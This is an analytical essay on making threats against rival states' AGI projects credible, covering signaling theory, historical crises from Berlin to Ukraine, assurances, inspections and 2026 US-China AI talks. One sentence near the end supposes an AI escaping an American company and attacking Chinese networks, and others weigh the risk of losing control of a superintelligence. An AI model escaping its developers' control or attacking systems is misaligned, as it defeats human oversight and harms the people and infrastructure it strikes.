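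Robert Johnson reassured his colleagues by arguing that China's leaders were cautious and wanted their country to survive. The same argument could apply to a Chinese government that controlled an AGI, but it would not reassure a president who thought nobody could control the AGI.

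## Bluffs, and signals that a threat is meant

In August 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked over lunch how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Asking risked little, so Moscow might well have sent him whether it planned to strike or only wanted to frighten Beijing.

A threat over AGI could leave its target with the same doubt. Suppose the owner of an AGI project gives a 10% chance that its rival is *resolved*, meaning that the rival will strike if the project continues. A resolved rival always makes the threat, and an unresolved one bluffs with probability *b*. Once the owner has heard the threat, its belief that the rival is resolved should be:

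0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9·b)

| How often an unresolved rival bluffs | The owner's belief after a threat |
|---|---|
| Always | 10% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| One time in five | 36% |
| One time in ten | 53% |
| Never | 100% |

In two of the earlier examples, the target stopped only if it put the chance of a strike above about 0.43. The threat raises the target's estimate that far only if b is below about 14%. A target that expected to suffer for complying stopped only if it put the chance above about 0.70, which requires b to be below about 5%.

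A government unwilling to strike has no reason to keep b that low if a failed bluff does it no harm. It gains a great deal if the bluff works, so it should bluff every time. A threat then leaves the owner's belief at 10%, and the owner ignores it even when the rival is sincere. Yudkowsky sensibly wants states that intend to strike to say so plainly, but states with no such intention could use the same words. China's *People's Daily* printed the warning "don't say we didn't warn you" before the wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It printed the phrase again in 2019, during a trade dispute with the United States, and no war followed.

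The owner's starting belief also matters a great deal. If the owner had initially thought there was a 30% chance that the rival was resolved, the threat would work even if unresolved states bluffed more than half the time.

### Making a threat costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a threat that a bluffer would hesitate to copy. The leader can *sink costs* by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later if he does not follow through. For the second, Fearon mainly has in mind punishment by voters and other domestic groups, which he calls *audience costs*.

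The earlier figures show how the two methods differ. Suppose two governments each see an even chance of harm from a rival's AGI. One fears a loss of 100 and would gain slightly by striking. The other fears a loss of 40, and striking would leave it 6 worse off than holding back. If the rival stops, this second government avoids an expected loss of 20. So if it were sure that a bluff would work, it would accept a loss of up to 20 from the deployment that made the bluff convincing. Nuclear war is a loss of 100 on this scale, and no government would accept a fifth of that to move bombers. An ordinary deployment therefore cannot rule out a bluff, though it can discourage one that seems unlikely to work. If the deployment involves a loss of 1, for instance, bluffing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of success.

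Tying hands requires a smaller loss. If the second government would lose more than 6 by backing down in public, it would rather strike, so its threat is no longer a bluff. It loses nothing if the rival gives in, but if the rival refuses, the government starts a war it did not want. In Fearon's model too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. Leaders in his model never bluff with either signal, which is hard to reconcile with how Khrushchev and Nixon behaved.

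In a dispute over AGI, an American president could make it harder for himself to back down by asking Congress to authorise force against any foreign project that fully automates AI research, by announcing a deadline on television, or by signing a treaty promising allies that he would act. Xi could issue a demand in his own name rather than through a ministry spokesman. Journalists and political rivals would quote these words back at a leader who did nothing.

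A government could sink costs by keeping bombers and missile units within range of the datacenters for months, or by ordering its companies out of the rival's market before a war closed it. It could also stop its own most advanced training runs. A government that feared extinction would want to do this anyway, but one that feared only coming second would find it ruinous. Stopping would therefore be good evidence that fear of extinction lay behind the threat, though it would not prove that the government was willing to go to war.

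Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states rarely tie their hands, because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war". He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its members some room to decide whether to fight, and that states don't give computers the power to start a war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. In his view, leaders avoid some ways of tying their hands precisely because they would work.

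A president would have good reason to avoid binding commitments over AGI, because intelligence about a foreign laboratory could easily be wrong. If Reiter is right, governments will probably signal with deployments instead, but by the figures above, those would cost too little to remove much doubt.

### Displaying the means of sabotage

The target has to believe that its rival both can and wants to carry out the threat. *Refining MAIM* lists these as separate conditions for deterrence. Capability is easy to prove with missiles. China can parade its launchers through Beijing without revealing anything that would help the United States protect its cities from them.

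Sabotage tools are much harder to show off, because proving that the threat is real would destroy some of the means to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single "zero-day" in Slack or the iPhone, meaning a software flaw its maker doesn't know about, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But if American hackers proved to Beijing that they could enter a Chinese laboratory's network, the laboratory's engineers would close the hole and look for others. If the Americans revealed that they had an agent inside, the police would look for him.

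Hendrycks and his co-authors say that under MAIM, each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they also recommend developing attacks that leave few signs, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to give a saboteur cover. Engineers who think that a run failed by accident have not received a warning. Even if the saboteur claims responsibility, the engineers may doubt it, since a state that had done nothing could claim credit for any failed run it heard about.

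A state could partly solve this problem by giving up one tool and hinting that it has more. It could also rely on its record, as the United States can with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. But *Refining MAIM* notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and past success against Iran doesn't show that American hackers can get into a particular Chinese laboratory next month. *Refining MAIM* also suggests that a state could prove its determination by escalating gradually. However, each step would give the target practice in defending itself.

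Sometimes an attacker can still use a tool to signal a threat after the victim has found it. In early 2024 American officials said that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had been hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport companies. A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. By then the Americans had been removing the hackers for months.

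Bombers and missiles remain useful even after everyone has seen them. A government that wants its rival to take its threat seriously may therefore threaten an air strike, even if it would much rather use hackers.

### Khrushchev's Berlin deadlines

On November 27, 1958, Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to make progress in talks on turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city. The Western powers would then have had to either deal with a government they did not recognise or force their way through.

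Selvage, in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, translates the Polish minutes of a private meeting held 17 days before the ultimatum. "War will not result from it," Khrushchev told the Polish leaders. He expected tension and some kind of blockade, but he thought the West would not fight because Soviet missiles could now hit the United States. He also wrongly predicted that de Gaulle would not actively support West Germany. The ultimatum was only partly a bluff, because Khrushchev could have signed the treaty whenever he liked, but he pretended to accept more risk of war than he really would.

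Khrushchev's missiles were also less impressive than he implied. AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962* describes the Soviet nuclear arsenal as only partly operational, but says news and pictures of Soviet tests had a strong effect in Western capitals. Western leaders took the danger seriously but did not give up West Berlin. In July 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for over $3 billion in extra military spending and for authority to call up reservists, a clear case of sinking costs.

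Khrushchev withdrew and renewed his deadline twice, then abandoned it for good in October 1961. By then the East Germans had built the Berlin Wall. *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (Zubok, 1993) describes how skilled workers had been leaving East Germany through the open border in Berlin, and the wall stopped them. Khrushchev had solved one of his main problems without carrying out his threat, so his retreat is poor evidence that he had been afraid to act.

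That same month Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defense secretary, gave a speech describing how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. Kempe, in *Berlin 1961*, says that Kennedy was calling Khrushchev's bluff. The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev dropped the deadline, because he had done so four days earlier. But it was believable, even though it required no sacrifice, because Khrushchev knew how few long-range missiles he had and could tell that the Americans now knew it too. A government could similarly prove that it was watching a rival's secret AI project by privately telling the rival an accurate detail about it, though this might also expose the government's source.

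### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon believed in nuclear threats partly because of the Korean War. Eisenhower, whom he served as vice president, said that a warning sent through India's prime minister in 1953 had played a decisive part in ending the war. When a State Department official searched the files in 1965, he found no record of a message that specific. Burr and Kimball (2015) argue in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"* that other considerations mattered far more to Mao.

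In July 1969 Nixon sent North Vietnam a private warning of "measures of great consequence and force" unless peace talks had produced a solution by November 1. The navy had already been practising mine-laying in the Philippines, in the hope that Hanoi would notice. But Nixon called off his planned attack, partly because of the anti-war demonstrations due that autumn. Instead, he held a secret worldwide nuclear alert from October 13 to 30. More bombers stood ready to take off, a destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship, and in the last few days bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over Alaska. Nixon wanted Moscow to think he might be crazy enough to go further, so that it would press North Vietnam to compromise. Moscow did not change its policy.

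Nixon had removed most of what might have made the alert convincing. He hid it from the American public and NATO allies, so backing down would not hurt him politically. The Pentagon wanted actions the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening. Krepon (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*, concludes that Nixon could not scare the Kremlin enough without also scaring his own public and allies.

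It is less clear what Soviet leaders made of the alert. Krepon writes that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, correctly took Nixon's mixed messages as a bluff. But Burr and Kimball have found no Soviet source that shows awareness of the alert as a whole. A document in their earlier collection, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002), shows only that the Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden.

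The purpose of the October 1969 nuclear alert is still uncertain. State Department historians found no definitive explanation in the records, according to FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The alert may have concerned Vietnam, or Nixon may have been warning the Soviet Union not to attack China. Soviet analysts, who lacked access to the American files, had little hope of working out which it was at the time. An American alert over a Chinese AI laboratory could just as easily look like preparation for a war over Taiwan.

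Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge that the alert was dangerous as well as ineffective. They report that the commanders, who did not know what the alert was for, resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others in ways that suited their own organisations. The alert also overlapped with an annual nuclear command exercise. An intelligence official worried that the Soviets might intercept a practice order to use nuclear weapons while watching real American movements, and the Pentagon cut the exercise back.

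### Obama's red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, Barack Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria's civil war would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said crossing it would change his calculus, but he did not say what he would do.

By June 2013 Obama's government had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and it promised military support to the rebels. On August 21 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people outside Damascus. Obama had destroyers in range and decided to strike. Then the British parliament voted against taking part, and on August 31 he announced that he would ask Congress first. Congress looked likely to refuse. In September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. By the following summer it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes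 of chemicals.

The red line failed to deter a large chemical attack, but the threat of a strike then helped bring about a partial disarmament that few people had thought possible. Syria kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal. After a sarin attack in April 2017, Donald Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

There is little reliable evidence of what Assad believed. His forces' small attacks in early 2013 are consistent with his government testing how much counted as "a whole bunch". His acceptance of the Russian proposal suggests that he or Putin thought an American strike was still possible, even after Obama had turned to Congress. By then ships were in position and Obama had said publicly that he wanted to act, which was much stronger evidence that the threat was meant than a remark at a press conference.

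### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he announced a higher state of readiness for his nuclear forces, though American officials saw little actual change. That September, just before annexing four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. In March 2023 he said he would station tactical nuclear warheads in Belarus. *The Missiles of 1962*, a book chapter on nuclear politics, mentions that the United States reportedly installed sensors a month later to detect nuclear use in Ukraine. Moving warheads is more burdensome than giving a speech, but not burdensome enough to deter a leader who is bluffing.

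The warnings seem to have delayed some Western aid. In March 2022 the United States refused to help transfer Polish fighter jets to Ukraine, saying that Russia might see this as escalation. Poland sent jets itself a year later. Western countries promised modern tanks in January 2023. American long-range missiles first arrived that October, and F-16 fighters in the summer of 2024. Biden did not let Ukraine fire the missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. Limited stocks and the need to train pilots also contributed to these delays. Nobody can say how many months of delay the warnings caused, but the delay may have helped Russia.

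Russia did not use nuclear weapons when its opponents crossed these lines. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson weeks after Russia annexed it, repeatedly attacked Crimea, and carried out attacks inside Russia. Finland and Sweden joined NATO despite Russian talk of putting nuclear weapons in the Baltic region. Russia responded to the long-range missiles by publishing its looser nuclear doctrine and firing a new missile with a conventional payload at the city of Dnipro.

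Each crossing gave Western governments some reason to doubt the next warning. Suppose they initially saw a 30% chance that Russia was resolved, and that a resolved Russia would have had a 30% chance of using a nuclear weapon after any one crossing. After four crossings without a nuclear response, their estimate that Russia was resolved should have fallen to about 9%. But this calculation treats all the lines as equally important, and Ukraine never came close to destroying the Russian army or retaking Crimea, so Russia's response to either is still unknown.

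Western governments never openly sent their own forces into the war in Ukraine or enforced a no-fly zone there. Putin's speeches may not be the reason, since Biden would have known that Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads even if Putin had never mentioned them.

American fear of Russian nuclear use was greatest in the autumn of 2022. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that intelligence agencies put the chance as high as 50% if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops near Kherson. The estimate apparently drew on intelligence about conversations among Russian leaders, which the Americans took more seriously than public threats because the Russians had not meant them to hear it. But a government that knows its rival is listening could stage such conversations, so they could also be a bluff.

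### What a leader pays for backing down

Tying hands works only if a leader who backs down suffers for it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any leaders who had suffered at home for backing down. Leaders nearly always left themselves room to retreat. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier threat. Voters who cared about national honour did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian governments did not see threats from democracies in the way the theory requires.

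They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Syria fits this finding. Polls in September 2013 showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, so Obama probably risked more at home by attacking than by holding back.

Defenders of audience cost theory reply that leaders avoid empty threats because they expect punishment, so historians rarely see any. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid empty threats simply because such threats are bad policy. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right. But voters would probably hold a president to a warning to China about AGI only if they already wanted him to act. Chinese officials might not understand American politics well enough to notice this pressure.

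Backing down might also hurt a leader abroad, if other states take his next threat less seriously. Daryl Press disputes this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied what officials said in private during the crises of the 1930s and the later crises over Berlin and Cuba, and found that they judged threats by the other side's current power and interests. Khrushchev let one Berlin deadline after another pass, yet American and British officials took his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

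Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong stage, because a reputation for backing down may do most of its harm before a crisis, when other states decide whom to challenge. Past behaviour can also shape what officials believe about another country's interests, so past behaviour and interests are harder to separate than Press supposes. In their statistical study, states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

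The two findings are compatible. Officials in the middle of a crisis have immediate evidence about troops and missiles, and may hardly think about what happened five years ago. Officials deciding whether to start a crisis have less of that evidence, so past behavior may matter more to them. Many of Obama's critics said that his retreat over Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in 2014. He answered that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush had more than 100,000 troops fighting in Iraq and nobody doubted American willingness to use force.

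For AGI, the subject of the earlier threat may matter a lot. Whether the United States backed down over Syria is very weak evidence of whether it thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. But if it announced a red line for AI and did nothing when China crossed it, China would have directly relevant evidence about America's interests. The next American threat over AI would then be harder to believe, even on Press's account.

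### Clear and vague red lines

A clear red line makes it harder for a government to pretend later that nobody crossed it. In the example of the government that feared a loss of 40, a threat was a bluff if the government would lose less than 6 by backing down. Suppose it would lose 2 by backing down from a vague warning and 8 by backing down from a precise public ultimatum. The warning would then be a bluff, but the government would carry out the ultimatum.

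Clear ultimatums are also informative because they are rare. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than explicit military threats. The leaders who did issue unambiguous ultimatums had almost always decided to fight, and some wanted an excuse to attack. So Beijing might well believe a precise American ultimatum over AGI, but it might also conclude that war was coming and start moving its chips and missiles.

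A clear line has the drawback of permitting everything short of it. In July 1961 Kennedy promised to defend West Berlin and said little about the eastern half of the city. Less than three weeks later, the East Germans began building the wall on their own side. Kennedy seems to have been relieved, and is said to have remarked that a wall was "a hell of a lot better than a war". He could accept the wall because his line still protected West Berlin, which mattered most to him.

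A red line drawn at fully automated AI research might protect much less, because a company could prepare everything and keep a few engineers in charge until it chose to remove them.

Vagueness makes this kind of planning riskier for the company. The United States has long refused to say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. A similarly vague warning about AI could cover algorithms or uses of chips that nobody had foreseen when the government issued it. It would also let a president wait if the evidence was poor. In the earlier example of false alarms, only 9 of the government's 28 alarms were real. A leader who had publicly promised to strike would be under pressure to act on the other 19.

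A vague warning is easy to copy, and each side will interpret it in the way that suits it, as Soviet officials did with Kennedy's warning about Cuba. For example, an American company could say its AI was only assisting the researchers.

A government can also be clear about the trigger and vague about the response, or the other way round. Clarity about the trigger seems more useful for AI, because a developer that does not know what is forbidden cannot avoid it. Leaving the response open would let the government start with hacking and negotiation. But the rival might then expect nothing worse than hacking, and the government could carry out trivial sabotage and claim that it had kept its word.

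The threatening state could also say that it might act before the rival reached the line. This would discourage a developer from preparing everything it needed to cross the line and stopping just short. But it would also make the line less reassuring, since a developer that stayed within the limit could no longer be sure it was safe.

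## Assurances to a state that stops

Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the person being threatened believes he won't be shot if he stops. Similarly, a government has no reason to give up its AGI project if it expects its rival to attack or overtake it anyway.

In the earlier example, the project was worth 50 to its owner, a strike destroyed 30% of that value, and the punishment was 100. If the owner sees an 80% chance of a strike and punishment if it continues, it expects to lose 92. If it stops, it loses the 50, plus 100 times the chance that its rival punishes it anyway, so it stops only if it puts that chance below 42%. If it sees an 80% chance of punishment either way, it expects to lose 130 by stopping and only 92 by continuing, so it continues. Moving bombers closer may make the threat more convincing, but it can also make the owner doubt that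 stopping will spare it from punishment.

The harm that the datacenters' owner expects if it stops includes what its rival will do with an AGI of its own. If the owner expects enough harm, it will refuse to comply even with a threat that it fully believes, and a state that expects AGI to bring domination probably expects that much. Most of the expected harm disappears if the threatening state halts its own work too.

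A one-sided ban therefore needs a much harsher threat than mutual restraint does. An American president who told China to stop while American companies carried on would be asking Beijing to accept the outcome that MAIM's proposers expect every great power to resist. American policy in late 2026 leaned towards restraining only China, though without any threat of a strike. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

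Even a mutual halt today would preserve the American lead, so China might ask for chips or other compensation before agreeing.

### Libya, Ukraine and Iran

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The two governments offered better relations but no formal promise to protect his rule. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces were crushing an uprising, Western air forces began bombing them under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

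The 2011 bombing of Libya had nothing to do with its weapons program. Much of the country's centrifuge equipment was still in crates in 2003, so Gaddafi might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had kept the program. But within days of the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The Americans had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have obliged them to fight. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, which the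 memorandum did not require, but no troops.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. In return, the powers lifted sanctions. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The other powers stayed in, but most large companies stopped trading with Iran to avoid losing the American market. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

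In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". An American promise to halt AI development would raise the same doubt. A treaty would be firmer, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

These cases are only a partial guide to AGI. Gaddafi had little left to deter an attack with, whereas China would still have nuclear weapons after stopping an AGI project. China would have less reason than Libya to fear an invasion and more reason to fear that American companies were secretly continuing their own AGI projects.

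### Bargains that lasted

Other promises have held for decades. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their 1963 promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States kept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba even after the Soviet Union collapsed. The 1972 treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, until George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it. Nearly every country has joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency.

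Under the agreements between the superpowers, each side could respond to cheating by resuming whatever it had given up. If the Soviet Union had caught the United States building forbidden missile defences, it could have built more missiles. Gaddafi could not resume his nuclear programme in the same way after his centrifuge parts had been shipped to Tennessee. A mutual halt on AGI would resemble the superpowers' agreements more closely, since both countries would keep their researchers and could start again. Each side could therefore accept the other's promise more easily, but could also cheat more quickly.

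Some long-lived agreements were also less successful than they looked. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons program for almost all of the next two decades.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. Each state would rather hold back than race, as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. Their argument needs those two figures the other way round.)

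Suppose a state gives probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above about 11%. With these payoffs, inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough to justify holding back.

That threshold is low partly because a state left behind gets 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get in a race. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind is worth −50, the threshold rises to about 86%. They could answer that a race is nearly as bad, because it risks war and loss of control, and because even the winner might lose its democracy to whoever controlled the superintelligence. If a mutual race is worth −45 and being left behind is still worth −50, the threshold falls to about 38%. The argument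 therefore depends on how much safer a state is when both race than when only its rival does.

A rational state might race to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

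A study described in a RAND newsletter finds that the race could instead be a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone would not stop such a race, because each state would want to build even if it were sure its rival had stopped. Each state would also need to expect punishment for building.

### Inducements and joint enforcement

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis proposes moving the red line back to chips and datacenters, which would give states more time to notice a violation. He also recommends research on combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that states would share the benefits of AI. He recommends this partly because of his experience with tabletop exercises, in which players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects, but he had yet to see hacking or even military strikes halt them.

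An earlier red line makes inducements more important, because it also restricts harmless uses of AI. The other state might offer approved models for medical research, for example. A promise to share the benefits of today's AI would be easier to believe than a promise to share a superintelligence, whose owner could stop sharing at any time.

Members of a treaty like the one Yudkowsky proposes could agree in advance on what counts as a violation, who examines the evidence and which penalties to try before force. A state accused of cheating would then know what it had to do to end the penalties. Katzke and Futerman think such a treaty would rarely need military enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger of a race would have little reason to cheat.

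Any such treaty has to deal with vetoes, because the United States, China and Russia can each block action by the UN Security Council, and they include the states most likely to be accused. The Iran agreement addressed this with a mechanism called *snapback*. If a member accused Iran of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

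A treaty could make the promise to a state that stops much clearer without making it much safer to threaten a nuclear power, which the other members would again have to do if the United States or China broke a joint ban.

### Inspection and secrecy

A state proves its restraint by letting others see its datacenters, but this can also help them plan an attack. American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq during the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included those services. A government that remembered this would hesitate to let foreign inspectors study the power supplies and backup systems of its most important datacenters.

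Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence. Satellite images already show the largest datacenters, so declaring them reveals little. States could also separate the chips that train frontier models from those that run military AI, so inspectors would not need to see military systems. But Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become much harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

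A state that has stopped also has good reason to scatter its chips in case its rival attacks anyway, but this could look like preparation for a secret project. Nuclear arms control partly solved a similar problem by letting the superpowers count the missiles on each other's submarines without learning where the submarines patrolled. Governments could similarly count chips as they leave the factory. Chips that could certify how they were being used without revealing their location would also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy.

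### Preparing for a rival that does not stop

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that does not depend on a rival's promises. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever built AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it, and it would not require the United States to draw a red line or persuade China to accept inspectors.

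Michael Mazarr's similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, still includes assurances. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so he relies mainly on resilience, along with good intelligence and enough investment to keep up.

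Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, leaving no single moment at which one country could dominate another. If he is right, resilience is a good answer to the fear of domination, and much safer than bombing datacenters. Resilience would help less if progress were sudden. A promise to leave a rival's project alone would also fail to reassure anyone who thinks the project will kill everyone.

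Secure nuclear forces can also make it safer for a state to stop, because it has less to fear afterwards. But if the state has hardened its datacenters, it has less reason to stop, because a strike would do less damage. A government that wants its rival to stop should therefore prefer that the rival have secure nuclear forces but vulnerable datacenters.

### Talks between the United States and China

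When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that in September the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By September 24 the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

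After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced another round of talks for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes their official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

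In November Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

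Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

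Nothing announced so far limits what either country may build or promises that a country which stops will be safe. The channel could still prevent an accidental war, for example if an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks. But somebody would have to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

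In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed the test ban treaty, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Washington and Beijing have not announced any negotiations on limiting AI.
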